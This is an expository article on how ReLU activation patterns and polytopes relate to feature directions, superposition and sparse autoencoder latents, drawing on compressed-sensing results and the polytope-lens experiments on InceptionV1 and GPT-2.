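# How ReLU activation patterns relate to feature directions and sparse autoencoder latents

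## Background: on/off codes, feature directions and sparse autoencoders

A neural network is a function made of layers. Each layer multiplies its input, a list of numbers, by a matrix of learned weights, adds a constant to each result and applies a simple nonlinear function. The resulting numbers are the layer's activations, which go to the next layer. One widely used nonlinear function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers as they are and turns negative numbers into zero. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to work out what a trained network computes and how, describe a ReLU layer in two ways. They can note which of its units are on and which are off, or they can write its activations as a sum of vectors, each of which stands for some property of the input, such as "this text is in French". Researchers disagree about how the two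 descriptions are related.

### Neurons, patterns and regions

A ReLU neuron computes

ReLU(w·x + b) = max(0, w·x + b),

where x is the vector of n numbers that arrives at the layer, w is the neuron's vector of weights and b is its bias, a constant. The inputs for which w·x + b is exactly zero form a hyperplane: a line if x has two coordinates, a plane if it has three, and in general a flat surface with one dimension fewer than the space around it. On one side of the hyperplane the neuron is on, and its output grows in proportion to the distance from the surface. On the other side it is off and its output is zero.

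A layer of d neurons has d hyperplanes, one for each neuron. An input's activation pattern is a binary vector of length d, with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each that is off. The pattern has several names in the literature, including "spline code" in *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (Black, Sharkey and colleagues, 2022). An activation region is the set of all inputs with the same pattern. Each neuron confines the region to one side of its hyperplane, so the region is a convex polytope, possibly unbounded. No neuron switches on or off within a region, so the layer is an affine map there (a linear map plus a constant). This map has the layer's weights and biases, with the rows for the neurons that are off set to zero.

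A small case in the plane has everything in it. Let the layer have two neurons, ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂). Their hyperplanes are the lines x₁ + x₂ = 1 and x₁ = x₂, which cross at (0.5, 0.5) and cut the plane into four wedges. One point from each wedge gives the four patterns:

| Input | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | x₁ − x₂ | Pattern | Affine map in the region | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 2 | 1 | 11 | (x₁ + x₂ − 1, x₁ − x₂) | (2, 1) |
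| (1, 2) | 2 | −1 | 10 | (x₁ + x₂ − 1, 0) | (2, 0) |
| (0.2, 0.1) | −0.7 | 0.1 | 01 | (0, x₁ − x₂) | (0, 0.1) |
| (0.1, 0.2) | −0.7 | −0.1 | 00 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) |

The point (2, 1) comes out unchanged only because of the numbers in this example. Neighbouring maps give the same output on the border between their regions. On the line x₁ = x₂, for example, the second neuron outputs zero under both formulas. The layer is therefore continuous, but its slope changes abruptly at the hyperplanes.

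Deep networks stack such layers, and an activation pattern can cover several of them at once. The boundaries that a later layer adds bend where they meet a boundary from an earlier layer, because the affine map that feeds the later neuron changes there. Hanin and Rolnick (2019), in *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, proved that the activation regions are still convex. They also distinguished these from linear regions, the pieces of input space on which the whole network follows one linear formula. For instance, if a later layer is entirely off across several activation regions, those regions all produce the same constant output and merge into a single linear region. A network therefore has at least as many activation regions as linear regions, and the two numbers are close for most settings of the weights.

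### How many patterns can occur

With two neurons in the plane, all four conceivable patterns turn up. A third line already spoils this: three lines cut the plane into at most seven pieces, so one of the eight patterns has no input that produces it. For d hyperplanes in n dimensions the number of patterns is at most

C(d,0) + C(d,1) + … + C(d,n),

where C(d,i) is the number of ways to choose i things out of d. *A Framework for the construction of upper bounds* (2018) gives a proof by induction. Suppose d − 1 hyperplanes are in place and add one more. The new total is the old one plus the number of old regions that the new hyperplane cuts in two. In the plane this is easy to follow, since the new line crosses at most d − 1 others, which break it into at most d pieces, and each piece splits one region. Eight lines thus give at most 1 + (1 + 2 + … + 8) = 37 regions. The trading firm Jane Street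 has published a plot of just such a layer, with eight neurons on a two-dimensional input, where 37 of the 2⁸ = 256 patterns are possible.

Hyperplanes in general position (in the plane, no two lines parallel and no three through one point) reach the bound. The input dimension limits the number of patterns. If there are no more neurons than input dimensions, the sum equals 2ᵈ and every pattern can occur. If there are many more neurons than dimensions, the sum grows roughly as dⁿ/n!, far below 2ᵈ.

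Hanin and Rolnick found that depth rarely multiplies the number of regions exponentially, though in principle it could. They proved that, for random weights that meet some mild conditions, the average number of regions in a given volume of input space has a bound of the same form as for a single layer, whatever the depth. They also trained small networks on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and counted the regions in two-dimensional slices through the input space. The count started near half the square of the number of neurons, or about 1,800 for three layers of twenty, and changed little over twenty passes through the data. These slices sample only a little of the input space. A language model layer's input has hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and across that whole space there are still far too many possible patterns to list.

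### Feature directions

Reading a layer one neuron at a time is not much easier, because many neurons are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated properties. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton et al., 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Most interpretability research has instead looked for meaning in directions, which are combinations of neurons.

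The standard statement comes from Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents. (They admit that a satisfactory definition is hard to find; their working one is a property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron of its own.) Each feature i has a value zᵢ on a given input and a feature direction aᵢ, a fixed vector, and the activation vector is approximately the weighted sum

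x ≈ z₁a₁ + z₂a₂ + … + zₘaₘ.

The values may depend on the text in nonlinear ways, but the activations must depend linearly on the values. The linear representation hypothesis is the claim that networks represent their features this way. Its best-known support is older than the name and comes from word embeddings, which assign a vector to each word. Taking the vector for "king", subtracting the one for "man" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen".

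It is less clear how much of a network the hypothesis covers. In *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Lee, Canby and colleagues (2026) distinguish a strong version, in which all features are directions, from a weak version, in which some are. The strong version has known counterexamples. Several language models place the days of the week around a circle, and some recurrent networks store a token's position in nested shells. The weak version is hard to refute. Even the word analogy results are inconsistent, since one popular set of embeddings scored 75% on an early analogy test and under 30% on a larger one. Results also depend on the choice of feature. Lee and colleagues describe linear classifiers on a network that plays the board game Othello, which reached only 62 to 75% accuracy when classifying stones as black or white, but 99% when classifying them as "mine" or "yours".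 They conclude that a claim of linearity is well defined only for a specified model, location in the model, feature and dataset.

### Superposition and interference

A space of n dimensions has room for only n mutually perpendicular directions, and a language model presumably needs far more features than that. Elhage and colleagues propose that the network represents more features than it has dimensions by using directions that are not quite perpendicular, which they call superposition. The number of nearly perpendicular directions that fit in a space grows exponentially with n.

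The price is interference. To estimate feature i from the activations, take the dot product with a read-off vector bᵢ. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026), in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, write out what that yields:

bᵢ·x = zᵢ(bᵢ·aᵢ) + Σⱼ≠ᵢ zⱼ(bᵢ·aⱼ).

The sum on the right is the interference, the contribution of other active features to the estimate of this one. A feature's read-off vector can differ from its direction. Suppose "cat" has the direction (1, 0) and "happy" has the direction (1, 1). These directions overlap, but the read-off vectors (1, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "happy" recover both features perfectly, because each is perpendicular to the other feature's direction.

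When there are more features than dimensions, no choice of read-off vectors removes every overlap, but a ReLU can remove some of the resulting errors. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks*, work through an example with three features in a plane. Their directions have length 1 and are 120° apart, so any two have a dot product of −½, and the directions themselves serve as the read-off vectors. If only the first feature is active, with value 1, the estimates are 1, −½ and −½, and a ReLU sets the two false ones to zero, so recovery is exact. If two features are active, each with value 1, the estimates are ½, ½ and −1, and the ReLU leaves the right features on at half their true values. If all three are equally active, the directions cancel and x is zero, so no method can distinguish this input from one with no active features.

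So superposition depends on sparsity, meaning that few features are active at once. Garg and colleagues show that to read off any k active features out of m with fixed vectors, a layer needs a number of dimensions that grows almost as k², but only as the logarithm of m. A layer can therefore store exponentially many features, provided few of them occur together. If the read-off is not restricted to fixed vectors, a dimension that grows in proportion to k, again with a logarithmic factor, is enough. Adding a bias and a ReLU to each read-off does not help significantly in their setting. However, they require success on every combination of k features, whereas the scheme with three directions in the plane works well only as long as its bad combinations are rare.

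Interference can also help reconstruction. Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026), in *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, trained small autoencoders to compress records of which words occur in a passage, and found that words that tend to appear together got overlapping directions. Because of this overlap, the presence of "December" helps to reconstruct "Christmas".

### Sparse autoencoders

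In a real network nobody knows the features or their directions in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second, much simpler network that researchers train on the activations of the first in order to estimate them. It has an encoder and a decoder, which in the notation of *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) are

f(x) = ReLU(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f(x) + b_dec.

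The entries of f(x) are the latents, and there are usually many more of them than x has coordinates. Each latent has a row of W_enc, its read-off vector, and a column of W_dec, its candidate feature direction. The columns make up the dictionary. The reconstruction x̂ is a weighted sum of these directions, in line with the linear representation hypothesis. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) forced the two vectors of each latent to be the same because they expected the vector that detects a feature to match the one that defines it. The cat and happy vectors show why one might prefer to let the two differ.

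Training adjusts the weights to minimise

‖x − x̂‖² + λ(f₁(x) + f₂(x) + …).

The first term measures the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, weighted by λ. It is usually called an L1 penalty, because ReLU outputs are never negative and so their sum equals their L1 norm. The three directions in the plane add up to zero, so the latent values (1, 0, 0), (1.5, 0.5, 0.5) and (2, 1, 1) all reconstruct the same vector perfectly. Their sums are 1, 2.5 and 4, so the penalty is lowest for the first, which uses a single feature. Cunningham and colleagues also fix the length of every dictionary vector at 1, because training could otherwise reduce the penalty by making the vectors longer and the latents smaller, without making the latents sparser. Sparsity is usually measured by L0, the average number of latents active on an input.

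Bricken and colleagues applied this method to a layer of 512 ReLU neurons. They trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 latents on eight billion activation vectors, and studied one with 4,096 latents most closely. They chose a simple encoder over more powerful ways to find sparse sums because a more powerful algorithm might find features that the network itself cannot use. It is safer to call what an autoencoder finds a "latent" than a "feature". Shi and colleagues distinguish the two because the method has yet to establish that they match, and because an autoencoder can split one feature across several latents and still reconstruct well.

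### Four positions

Black and colleagues treat regions as basic, a view they call the polytope lens. They argue that regions and their affine maps describe a ReLU network exactly, while the same direction may mean different things in different regions. Elhage and colleagues instead treat directions as basic, and the nonlinearity as a way to filter out interference and let the next layer compute new features. *Mathematical Models of Computation in Superposition* (2024) studies ReLU layers that compute on true-or-false features. This suggests that activation patterns could be reduced to features, with the features present in an input determining which neurons switch on. Alternatively, the two descriptions may complement each other. *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) estimates separately whether a feature is active and how strongly. It is natural to record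 the first with an on/off code and the second with a length along a direction.

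## What a code tells about a direction, and a direction about a code

Some links between activation patterns and directions follow from geometry alone. They hold for every ReLU layer, trained or randomly initialized, so each of the four positions must be consistent with them.

### One bit is a direction with a threshold

For a vector v and a number t, the inputs with v·x > t fill a half-space, and a ReLU neuron with weights v and bias −t is on for exactly these inputs. Every bit of an activation pattern is therefore a direction with a threshold, and choosing a threshold for any direction defines a bit. The direction here is the read-off vector, which is (1, −1) for "cat", not the feature direction.

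A bit records only whether the dot product v·x is above the neuron's threshold. With a threshold of zero, v·x = 0.1 and v·x = 100 give the same bit. Several neurons with the same weights and different biases locate v·x more precisely. If their thresholds are 1, 2 and 3, the pattern 110 means that v·x is between 2 and 3.

### Scaling a vector

Multiplying x by a positive number c also multiplies w·x by c, so the sign of w·x stays the same. In a layer without biases, x and cx therefore share a pattern, and each activation region is a cone with its tip at the origin. Mohan, Simoncelli and colleagues (2019), in *Robust and interpretable blind image denoising via bias-free convolutional neural networks*, prove that multiplying the input of a whole ReLU network without biases by c multiplies every layer's output by c, so f(cx) = c·f(x).

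With biases, multiplying an input x by a positive number c can change its activation pattern. The input to a neuron's ReLU is c(w·x) + b, which changes sign at c = −b/(w·x) if that number is positive. In the two-neuron layer with outputs ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) and ReLU(x₁ − x₂), the multiples c(2, 1) give 3c − 1 for the first neuron and c for the second. The second neuron is on for every positive c, but the first is on only above c = 1/3. So (2, 1) has the pattern 11 and (0.2, 0.1) has the pattern 01. The two vectors point the same way, but their outputs, (2, 1) and (0, 0.1), point in different directions. Black and colleagues conclude more generally that scaling the activations of one layer can change the direction, and therefore the features, in later layers, and they looked for this effect in trained networks.

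Each neuron in a layer switches at most once along such a ray, so a ray passes through at most d + 1 regions of a layer with d neurons. Near the origin, the biases determine the pattern, except for neurons with zero bias. Far from the origin, the biases have little effect, and the pattern becomes the one the same layer would have without them.

Even within one region, scaling an input can change the direction of its output. The input (4, 2) lies in the same region as (2, 1) and has the output (5, 2), which is not a multiple of (2, 1), because the constant −1 in the affine map does not scale with the input. Black and colleagues' expectation that directions are scale-invariant within a polytope holds for differences between activation vectors, which only the linear part of the map affects. It holds for the vectors themselves only if the constant is zero. *On the Connection Between Adversarial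 Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) similarly splits the output of a ReLU classifier into a part that scales with the input and a part that comes from the biases and is constant within each linear region.

How much the constant matters depends on the network and the input. Mohan and colleagues measured it in networks that remove noise from photographs. It was small at the noise levels used in training but grew very rapidly beyond them, while the results got much worse. They then removed every bias and trained again, using noise with a standard deviation of at most 10 on pixel values from 0 to 255. The bias-free network still cleaned up images well at a standard deviation of 90.

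### One hidden direction, several input directions

Suppose a researcher has found a meaningful read-off vector u in a hidden layer and wants to know what it measures in the input. Within one activation region the layer is affine, so the reading u·h, where h is the layer's output, is an affine function of x. Its gradient is the sum of uᵢwᵢ over the neurons that are on, where wᵢ is the weight vector of neuron i. Mathematicians call this pulling u back to the input. For u = (1, 1), which simply adds the outputs of the two neurons, the results are:

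| Pattern | Reading u·h | Gradient in the input |
|---|---|---|
| 11 | 2x₁ − 1 | (2, 0) |
| 10 | x₁ + x₂ − 1 | (1, 1) |
| 01 | x₁ − x₂ | (1, −1) |
| 00 | 0 | (0, 0) |

Increasing x₂ raises the reading in region 10, lowers it in region 01 and doesn't change it in region 11. A single direction in the hidden layer therefore corresponds to a different input direction in each of these regions, and to none in region 00. Likewise, a feature direction in the input maps to the hidden layer differently in each region. A step of (1, 0) in the input becomes (1, 1), (1, 0), (0, 1) or (0, 0) in the hidden layer, depending on the activation pattern.

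A neuron in the next layer that adds the two outputs and subtracts 1 shows the effect. Its boundary is a straight line in the hidden layer but bends twice in the input space. There it follows x₁ − x₂ = 1 from the lower left to (1, 0), runs straight up to (1, 1), and then follows x₁ + x₂ = 2 towards the upper left. The inputs that turn the neuron on do not form a convex set, because (0, 2.5) and (0, −1.5) both turn it on but (0, 0.5), halfway between them, does not.

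All of this is compatible with the linear representation hypothesis, which allows feature values to depend nonlinearly on the input. But it means that a direction belongs to a particular layer. Carrying it to another layer requires specifying which region the input is in, or showing that the maps in the relevant regions agree. They may well agree roughly. Neighboring regions differ in whether one neuron is active, so their gradients differ by a single term uᵢwᵢ. Black and colleagues infer that regions with similar codes apply similar maps as long as no neuron has unusually large weights. Switching one neuron usually changes the map little in a layer of thousands, though it can matter much more in a layer of two.

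Trained denoising networks give an example of the pull-back. Each pixel of the output image is a fixed direction in the last layer, and pulling that direction back to the input gives the weight of each noisy input pixel in that output pixel. Mohan and colleagues plotted these weights for their bias-free networks. The weights form a local average that spreads over even areas and stops at edges, and the average widens as the noise increases. The networks can adapt their averaging to the image because the weights change from one activation region to the next, whereas a linear filter would use the same weights for every image.

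### From bits back to an angle

Besides helping to interpret directions, the activation pattern contains information about them. If a layer has no biases and its weights are drawn at random, with every direction equally likely, the patterns of two vectors x and y at an angle θ (in radians) differ, on average, in a fraction θ/π of their bits. Goemans and Williamson proved this in 1995 in *Improved Approximation Algorithms for Maximum Cut and Satisfiability Problems Using Semidefinite Programming*, where they used it to divide a graph's nodes into two groups with as many links as possible between them.

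Only the part of w that lies in the plane of x and y affects the signs of w·x and w·y. The neuron's hyperplane cuts that plane in a line through the origin. Because w is equally likely to point in any direction, the line is equally likely to lie at any angle. A half-turn of π takes the line through all its positions, and it separates x from y while it sweeps through the angle θ between them, so the probability of separation is θ/π. On average, vectors 60° apart therefore differ on a third of their bits, perpendicular vectors on half, and opposite vectors on all of them.

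With finitely many neurons, the fraction fluctuates around θ/π. Jacques, Laska and colleagues (2011), in *Robust 1-Bit Compressive Sensing via Binary Stable Embeddings of Sparse Vectors*, state that for M neurons the chance of an error larger than ε is at most 2exp(−2ε²M). For 1,000 neurons and ε = 0.05, this bound is 1.3%. For two vectors 60° apart, the typical error in the estimated angle is about 19° with 20 neurons and under 3° with 1,000.

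The θ/π formula depends on how the weights are distributed. Plan and Vershynin (2011), in *One-bit compressed sensing by linear programming*, give a counterexample in which every weight is +1 or −1. The vectors (1, 0, 0, …) and (1, ½, 0, …) are 27° apart, so the formula predicts that 15% of the bits will differ. But the second vector's dot product with the weights is ±1 ± ½, which always has the sign of its first term, so the two codes are identical however many neurons the layer has. *Non-Gaussian Hyperplane Tessellations and Robust One-Bit Compressed Sensing* (2018) points out that even the full set of such hyperplanes fails to separate some vectors that are far apart. Trained weights are not random, so θ/π is a baseline for comparison that a real layer may not follow.

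### Recovering a sparse vector from signs

If codes preserve angles, it should be possible to work backwards from a code to the vector. Engineers have studied this problem since *1 bit compressive sensing* (Boufounos and Baraniuk, 2008) introduced it. The motivation was sensor design, because a circuit that detects only whether a voltage is above or below zero is fast and uses little power. The task is to find an unknown vector x with n coordinates, at most k of them nonzero, from the signs of its dot products with m known random vectors. Those signs are the activation pattern of a random layer with m neurons and no biases.

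Jacques and colleagues prove that with enough neurons, any two k-sparse vectors of length 1 that share a code must lie close together. Fewer neurons than dimensions can be enough. For vectors with 10 non-zero coordinates out of 10,000, about 7,900 random neurons guarantee, with 99% probability, that any two vectors with the same code are at most 0.1 apart, an angle of about 6°. The guarantee covers all such vectors at once. It also holds for vectors that are sparse in any other set of perpendicular directions, because the random weights are equally likely to point in any direction.

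Plan and Vershynin gave an efficient method for finding this nearly unique answer. Of the vectors that reproduce every sign, it picks the one whose coordinates have the smallest sum of absolute values. It also fixes the total size of the dot products, because otherwise it would always pick the zero vector. The number of signs it needs for a given accuracy grows as k·log²(n/k), which is almost proportional to k, the number of non-zero coordinates.

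Jacques and colleagues show that no method can reduce the worst-case error below the order of k/m. *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds on One-Bit Compressed Sensing of Approximately Sparse Signals* (Chen, Mazumdar and Yuan, 2026) reports that an efficient algorithm now reaches this limit, apart from logarithmic factors. Vectors that are only approximately sparse, with a few large coordinates and many small ones, are much harder to recover. The best methods have an error of about (k/m)^(1/3) for these vectors. Chen and colleagues constructed two approximately sparse vectors that are about this far apart and have exactly the same signs, which rules out the error near (k/m)^(1/2) that Plan and Vershynin had believed possible. Ten times as many neurons therefore reduce the error about tenfold for exactly sparse vectors, but only by a factor of about two for approximately sparse ones. A language model's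 activations probably belong to the harder case, since sparse sums of features match them only approximately.

If the features are sparse, most activation patterns also never occur. A plane through the origin of three-dimensional space passes through at most six of the eight octants. Similarly, the weighted sums of k fixed feature directions form a subspace that can produce only a small share of the 2ᵐ conceivable patterns of m neurons. Jacques and colleagues bound the number of patterns for any collection of such subspaces, which need not be perpendicular to one another. With 10,000 features, at most 10 of them active at a time, and 1,000 neurons without biases, their bound implies that the 1,000-bit code carries at most about 205 bits of information.

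### Length, and what biases add

All these results concern vectors of length 1, because in a layer without biases x and cx have the same signs for any positive c, so no method can recover the length from the code. *One-bit compressive sensing with norm estimation* (Knudson, Saab and Ward, 2014) shows that biases make it possible to recover the length. Its main method treats the bias as a weight on an extra coordinate that always equals 1, so that w·x + b becomes the dot product of (w, b) and (x, 1). The layer now has no biases, and the earlier methods recover the direction of (x, 1). Dividing by the last coordinate gives x, including its length. For example, the inputs (2, 1) and (0.2, 0.1) point the same way, but (2, 1, 1) and (0.2, 0.1, 1) are 53° apart. If the biases are drawn from the same distribution as the weights, the codes of these two inputs differ on about 30% of the bits.

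Knudson and colleagues also have a method that recovers only the length of x and uses the distribution of the weights rather than their individual values. It gives every neuron a bias of −1 and draws the weights from a standard normal distribution. Then w·x varies from neuron to neuron with a standard deviation equal to the length of x, so the share of neurons that are on depends only on that length. The share is 16% for a vector of length 1, 31% for length 2 and 46% for length 10. It levels off near half, so it is a poor gauge of length for vectors that are long compared with the biases.

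Black and colleagues were mildly surprised that grouping inputs by code alone put those with similar meanings together, since the code seems to discard all magnitudes. Their explanation is that each code stands for a set of linear constraints, which confine the activations to a small region and so preserve much of the information about magnitude. This is right for the relative sizes of the activations even without biases, because relative sizes are part of the direction. The code preserves information about overall length only if the layer has biases that are not too small compared with the dot products.

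### Wide layers and narrow layers

In the plane, m lines through the origin make 2m wedges with an average angle of 180°/m. Two neurons without biases fix a direction to within about 90°, and a hundred fix it to within about 2°. The same precision takes more neurons in higher dimensions. Plan and Vershynin (2011) give a counting argument for this in *Dimension reduction by random hyperplane tessellations*. A set of m neurons defines at most 2ᵐ regions, and the number of small regions needed to cover every direction in n dimensions grows exponentially with n, so m must grow at least in proportion to n. They also prove that a number of random hyperplanes proportional to n is enough. For vectors with at most k nonzero entries, the requirement drops to roughly k·log(n/k), and for a finite list of vectors, to roughly the logarithm of the number of vectors.

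In a narrow layer, the code only loosely determines the input's direction. Suppose the layer has n neurons for n input dimensions, with perpendicular weight vectors and no biases. The inputs that share a code then fill an orthant, the n-dimensional counterpart of a quadrant, and two of them can be almost 90° apart. If the layer has fewer neurons than input dimensions, the input can move in some directions without changing either the code or the activation magnitudes.

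A wide layer's code can therefore come close to fixing the direction of its input, while a direction together with a length always fixes the code. Neither fact shows which of the two is the real representation. The recovery theorems are about random weights, so the same reconstruction is possible in a layer that has learned nothing, and nobody would say that such a layer's neurons represent anything. Experiments on trained networks may not settle the question either. *The Sign Code* (Göring, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that classifiers given only the signs can match wide and deep image models, but a code long enough to carry the class may carry the direction too.

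## The case that activation regions are the basic unit

In November 2022, two months after Elhage and colleagues published their account of superposition, Black and colleagues proposed activation regions as a better unit for describing networks. They did not reject directions, which had helped other researchers work out how an image classifier detects curves and rebuild its curve detectors by hand, but they saw two weaknesses in them. When a network has more features than dimensions, some directions must overlap and so carry more than one meaning. A direction may also keep its meaning only while the activation vector's length stays within a certain range.

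### How far a direction's meaning extends

If features are directions, the direction of an activation vector represents which features are in the input, and its length represents how strongly or certainly they are present. Doubling the vector should then strengthen those features without adding new ones, but in a ReLU network it can also add features by switching neurons in later layers on or off. Black and colleagues tested this on InceptionV1, an image classifier. When they scaled up a hidden layer's activations for a photo of a cougar, the network classified the photo as a cheetah.

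Some readers count near misses in favor of directions, since a cheetah is still a big cat. Some also objected that nobody should expect a direction to keep its meaning at lengths far outside the usual range. Black and colleagues agree, but they complain that the directions view then needs a "distribution of validity", a range of activations within which a direction has its usual meaning, and offers no way to find it.

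Activation regions might supply the range over which a direction keeps its meaning, since a step in a given direction has exactly the same effect throughout a region. An activation pattern for layers 9 to 11 identifies a region in the input space of layer 9 and shows which neurons are active in all three layers. There are too many regions to study individually, so Black and colleagues suggest that a feature is a group of neighboring regions with similar maps. They write that the region and direction views are identical inside one region. The disagreement is about whether a direction means the same thing throughout a layer.

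### Neighboring regions and similar maps

Grouping regions makes sense only if neighbors act alike. Black and colleagues expect this of regions whose codes have a small Hamming distance (the number of bits in which they differ), unless a neuron has unusually large weights. The algebra for one layer shows how far two maps can differ. Let neuron i have the weight vector wᵢ and add vᵢ times its output to the next layer. In the region with code s, the linear part of the map is

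A(s) = s₁v₁w₁ᵀ + s₂v₂w₂ᵀ + … + s_d v_d w_dᵀ,

where vwᵀ is the matrix that turns x into (w·x)v. Switching neuron i adds or removes one term. The size of that term is |vᵢ||wᵢ|, if size means the Frobenius norm (the square root of the sum of the squared entries). Two codes that differ in H bits therefore have maps that differ by at most H times the largest |vᵢ||wᵢ|.

Suppose a layer has a thousand neurons whose terms all have size 1 and are nearly perpendicular, and half the neurons are on. The matrix then has a size of about √500, or 22. Switching one neuron changes it by 1, which is 4.5% of its size, and switching fifty changes it by about √50, which is just under a third. But if one neuron's term has size 30, switching it changes the matrix by more than all the other active neurons contribute together. Lee Sharkey, one of the paper's two lead authors, told a reader that the change at a single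 boundary can be arbitrarily large if nothing limits the weights. The paper proposes the Frobenius norm as a measure of the difference between maps but reports no measurements of it, so how often trained networks break the rule is still unknown.

Inputs with similar meanings can also start far apart. Two photographs of cats, for example, may lie in distant regions whose maps bring them together in later layers. Black and colleagues call this representational convergence, and they suggest that much of what a network does is move inputs between regions in this way.

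### Clusters of activations and clusters of codes

They derived three predictions from this picture. The first was that a polysemantic direction has several meanings because it overlaps several regions, each with a single meaning.

They began by looking for regions with a single meaning. They collected activation vectors from InceptionV1 and GPT-2 small, a language model, and grouped them with HDBSCAN, an algorithm that finds dense clusters of points without a preset number of clusters. For GPT-2, according to Sharkey, they used six tokens from each 1,024-token passage and all 3,072 neurons of a layer. For InceptionV1, they used one fixed position in each image. Most clusters in both networks appeared to have one meaning. A middle layer of InceptionV1 had clusters for particular kinds of animal, and later layers of GPT-2 had clusters for DNA sequences and specific emotional states.

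They then reduced each GPT-2 activation vector to its binary code and clustered again by Hamming distance. (GPT-2 uses GELU, a smooth relative of ReLU, so its regions have no exact affine maps.) One cluster in an early layer contained "http" and "https", and one in a later layer contained different terms for groups of patients in medical trials. Codes for layers 9 to 11 produced a cluster for references to figures and tables, and codes for layers 7 to 11 produced one for spans of time.

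Black and colleagues judged these meanings by eye and give no counts, and one of their labels ends in a question mark. A bigger problem is that the clusters hardly distinguish the two views. They say themselves that any algorithm that groups sufficiently close activations or codes should find clusters with one meaning. Someone who believes in directions would expect the same, because two vectors that lie close together are nearly the same sum of features. The clusters of codes add little evidence, since even a random layer's code preserves the angles between vectors if the layer is wide.

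Black and colleagues learned more from a comparison with directions. They took activations from layer 4 of GPT-2 small and applied non-negative matrix factorization (NMF), which approximates every vector as a sum of non-negative multiples of a few fixed vectors, in this case 64. They then calculated the cosine similarity (the cosine of the angle) between each of these 64 directions and every activation vector, and noted which cluster of codes each activation vector belonged to. If a strong version of the polytope lens were right, even these directions should cross many boundaries and change their meaning with magnitude. But they were largely monosemantic, and so were NMF directions in InceptionV1. Black and colleagues concluded that some directions are coherent across all the regions of a layer.

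This counts against the strong version, but the test has two limits. Cosine similarity ignores length, so the plots cannot show whether a direction's meaning changes as the activations grow. The plots also include only the vectors most similar to each direction, which are the most likely to agree. Black and colleagues cite a study of the language model BERT in which Bolukbasi and colleagues warned that a neuron's strongest examples can suggest one simple concept when the neuron actually encodes something far more complex.

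### Boundaries between classes

The second prediction was that training puts more boundaries between images of different classes than between images of the same class. One reason to expect this is that, if ReLUs suppress interference, boundaries should lie between overlapping feature directions, so that one feature does not activate neurons that serve another. Another is that a classifier must separate classes that no single hyperplane can separate in the input space, which it does by folding that space along ReLU boundaries.

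Black and colleagues measured the density of boundaries between two images as the Hamming distance between their codes divided by the Euclidean distance between their activation vectors. They divided by distance because images of different classes are farther apart, and a longer line crosses more boundaries. In the trained InceptionV1, the density was lower between images of the same class than between images of different classes. A Welch's t-test, which compares two averages, gave t(1873.3) = −14.7 and p = 3.8 × 10⁻⁴⁶. The difference is therefore unlikely to be due to chance, but it is small, and it looks larger on the chart because the axis starts at 80% of the average density. The density within classes was not lower in an untrained copy of the network. In the trained network, the difference grew towards the output. Black and colleagues had expected this because early layers respond to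 lines and curves, which two photographs of dogs may not share, while later layers respond to fur and faces.

However, dividing by distance does not remove every effect of distance. With random hyperplanes through the origin, the number of differing bits is proportional to the angle θ between two vectors, while the straight-line distance between two vectors of length r is 2r·sin(θ/2). The density is therefore proportional to θ/(2 sin(θ/2)), which is 1.05 at 60° and 1.11 at 90°. If images of the same class are typically 60° apart and images of different classes 90° apart, the density is 6% lower within classes even though the hyperplanes are random. Training tends to bring images of a class together, especially in later layers, so this effect too would be absent from an untrained network and would grow towards the output.

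Black and colleagues partly meet this objection with another measurement. They moved from one image's activations to another's along an arc, which stays away from the origin, and estimated the density at each point from 150 random points nearby. In the early layer they plotted in detail, the density was highest in the middle of the path, where the predicted class changed often. They call the trend relatively weak, and in later layers the density fell along the path instead of peaking.

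*Deep Networks Always Grok and Here Is Why*, by Humayun and colleagues, offers independent support, as summarized in the critical essay *On polytopes*. The researchers found many boundaries close to the training examples early in training, but later found few there and many near the borders between classes. The essay explains this by treating boundary density as a rough measure of curvature. A ReLU network can bend only at boundaries, so it needs many of them where its output changes direction sharply, as a classifier's output does at the edges of classes. On this account, the shape of any single region is mostly noise. Similarly, when a sine curve is approximated with straight segments between randomly chosen points, the length of each segment is accidental, though averages over many segments may still show where the curve bends. If this explanation is right, the second prediction can succeed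 even if regions are not the units in which a network represents anything.

### Scaling an activation vector

The third prediction was that as an activation vector is scaled, the network's predicted class changes where the vector crosses many boundaries. If so, the boundaries would mark out the missing distribution of validity. To test this, Black and colleagues took the activations of single images in one of InceptionV1's earlier layers, multiplied them by a range of factors, and recorded the class scores and the local density of boundaries.

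The density of boundaries peaked about halfway between the origin and the original vector. Black and colleagues found the same peak in every direction they tried, even for vectors of random noise, so the boundaries seem to form a dense shell around the origin. The untrained network had no such shell. As the vectors grew beyond their original length, they crossed fewer boundaries, yet the predicted class still changed many times, which Black and colleagues had not expected. They conclude that boundaries mark at most the inner limit of a direction's valid range, and they call the support for this prediction partial.

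Some of the pattern follows from simple geometry. A neuron in the next layer switches at c = −b/(w·x), so it switches far out only if w·x is very small compared with b. If the values of w·x are spread evenly around zero, the number of neurons that switch beyond c is proportional to 1/c, and the density of boundaries falls as 1/c². Boundaries are then sparse far from the origin whatever the network has learned. Very close to the origin, only neurons with relatively small biases switch. If most biases have some typical size, the density peaks in between. Many networks start training with biases at or near zero, so nearly all their boundaries initially pass close to the origin. That alone could explain why the untrained network had no shell. As Sharkey explained to a reader, the shell is a place that many boundaries pass through, and they continue beyond it.

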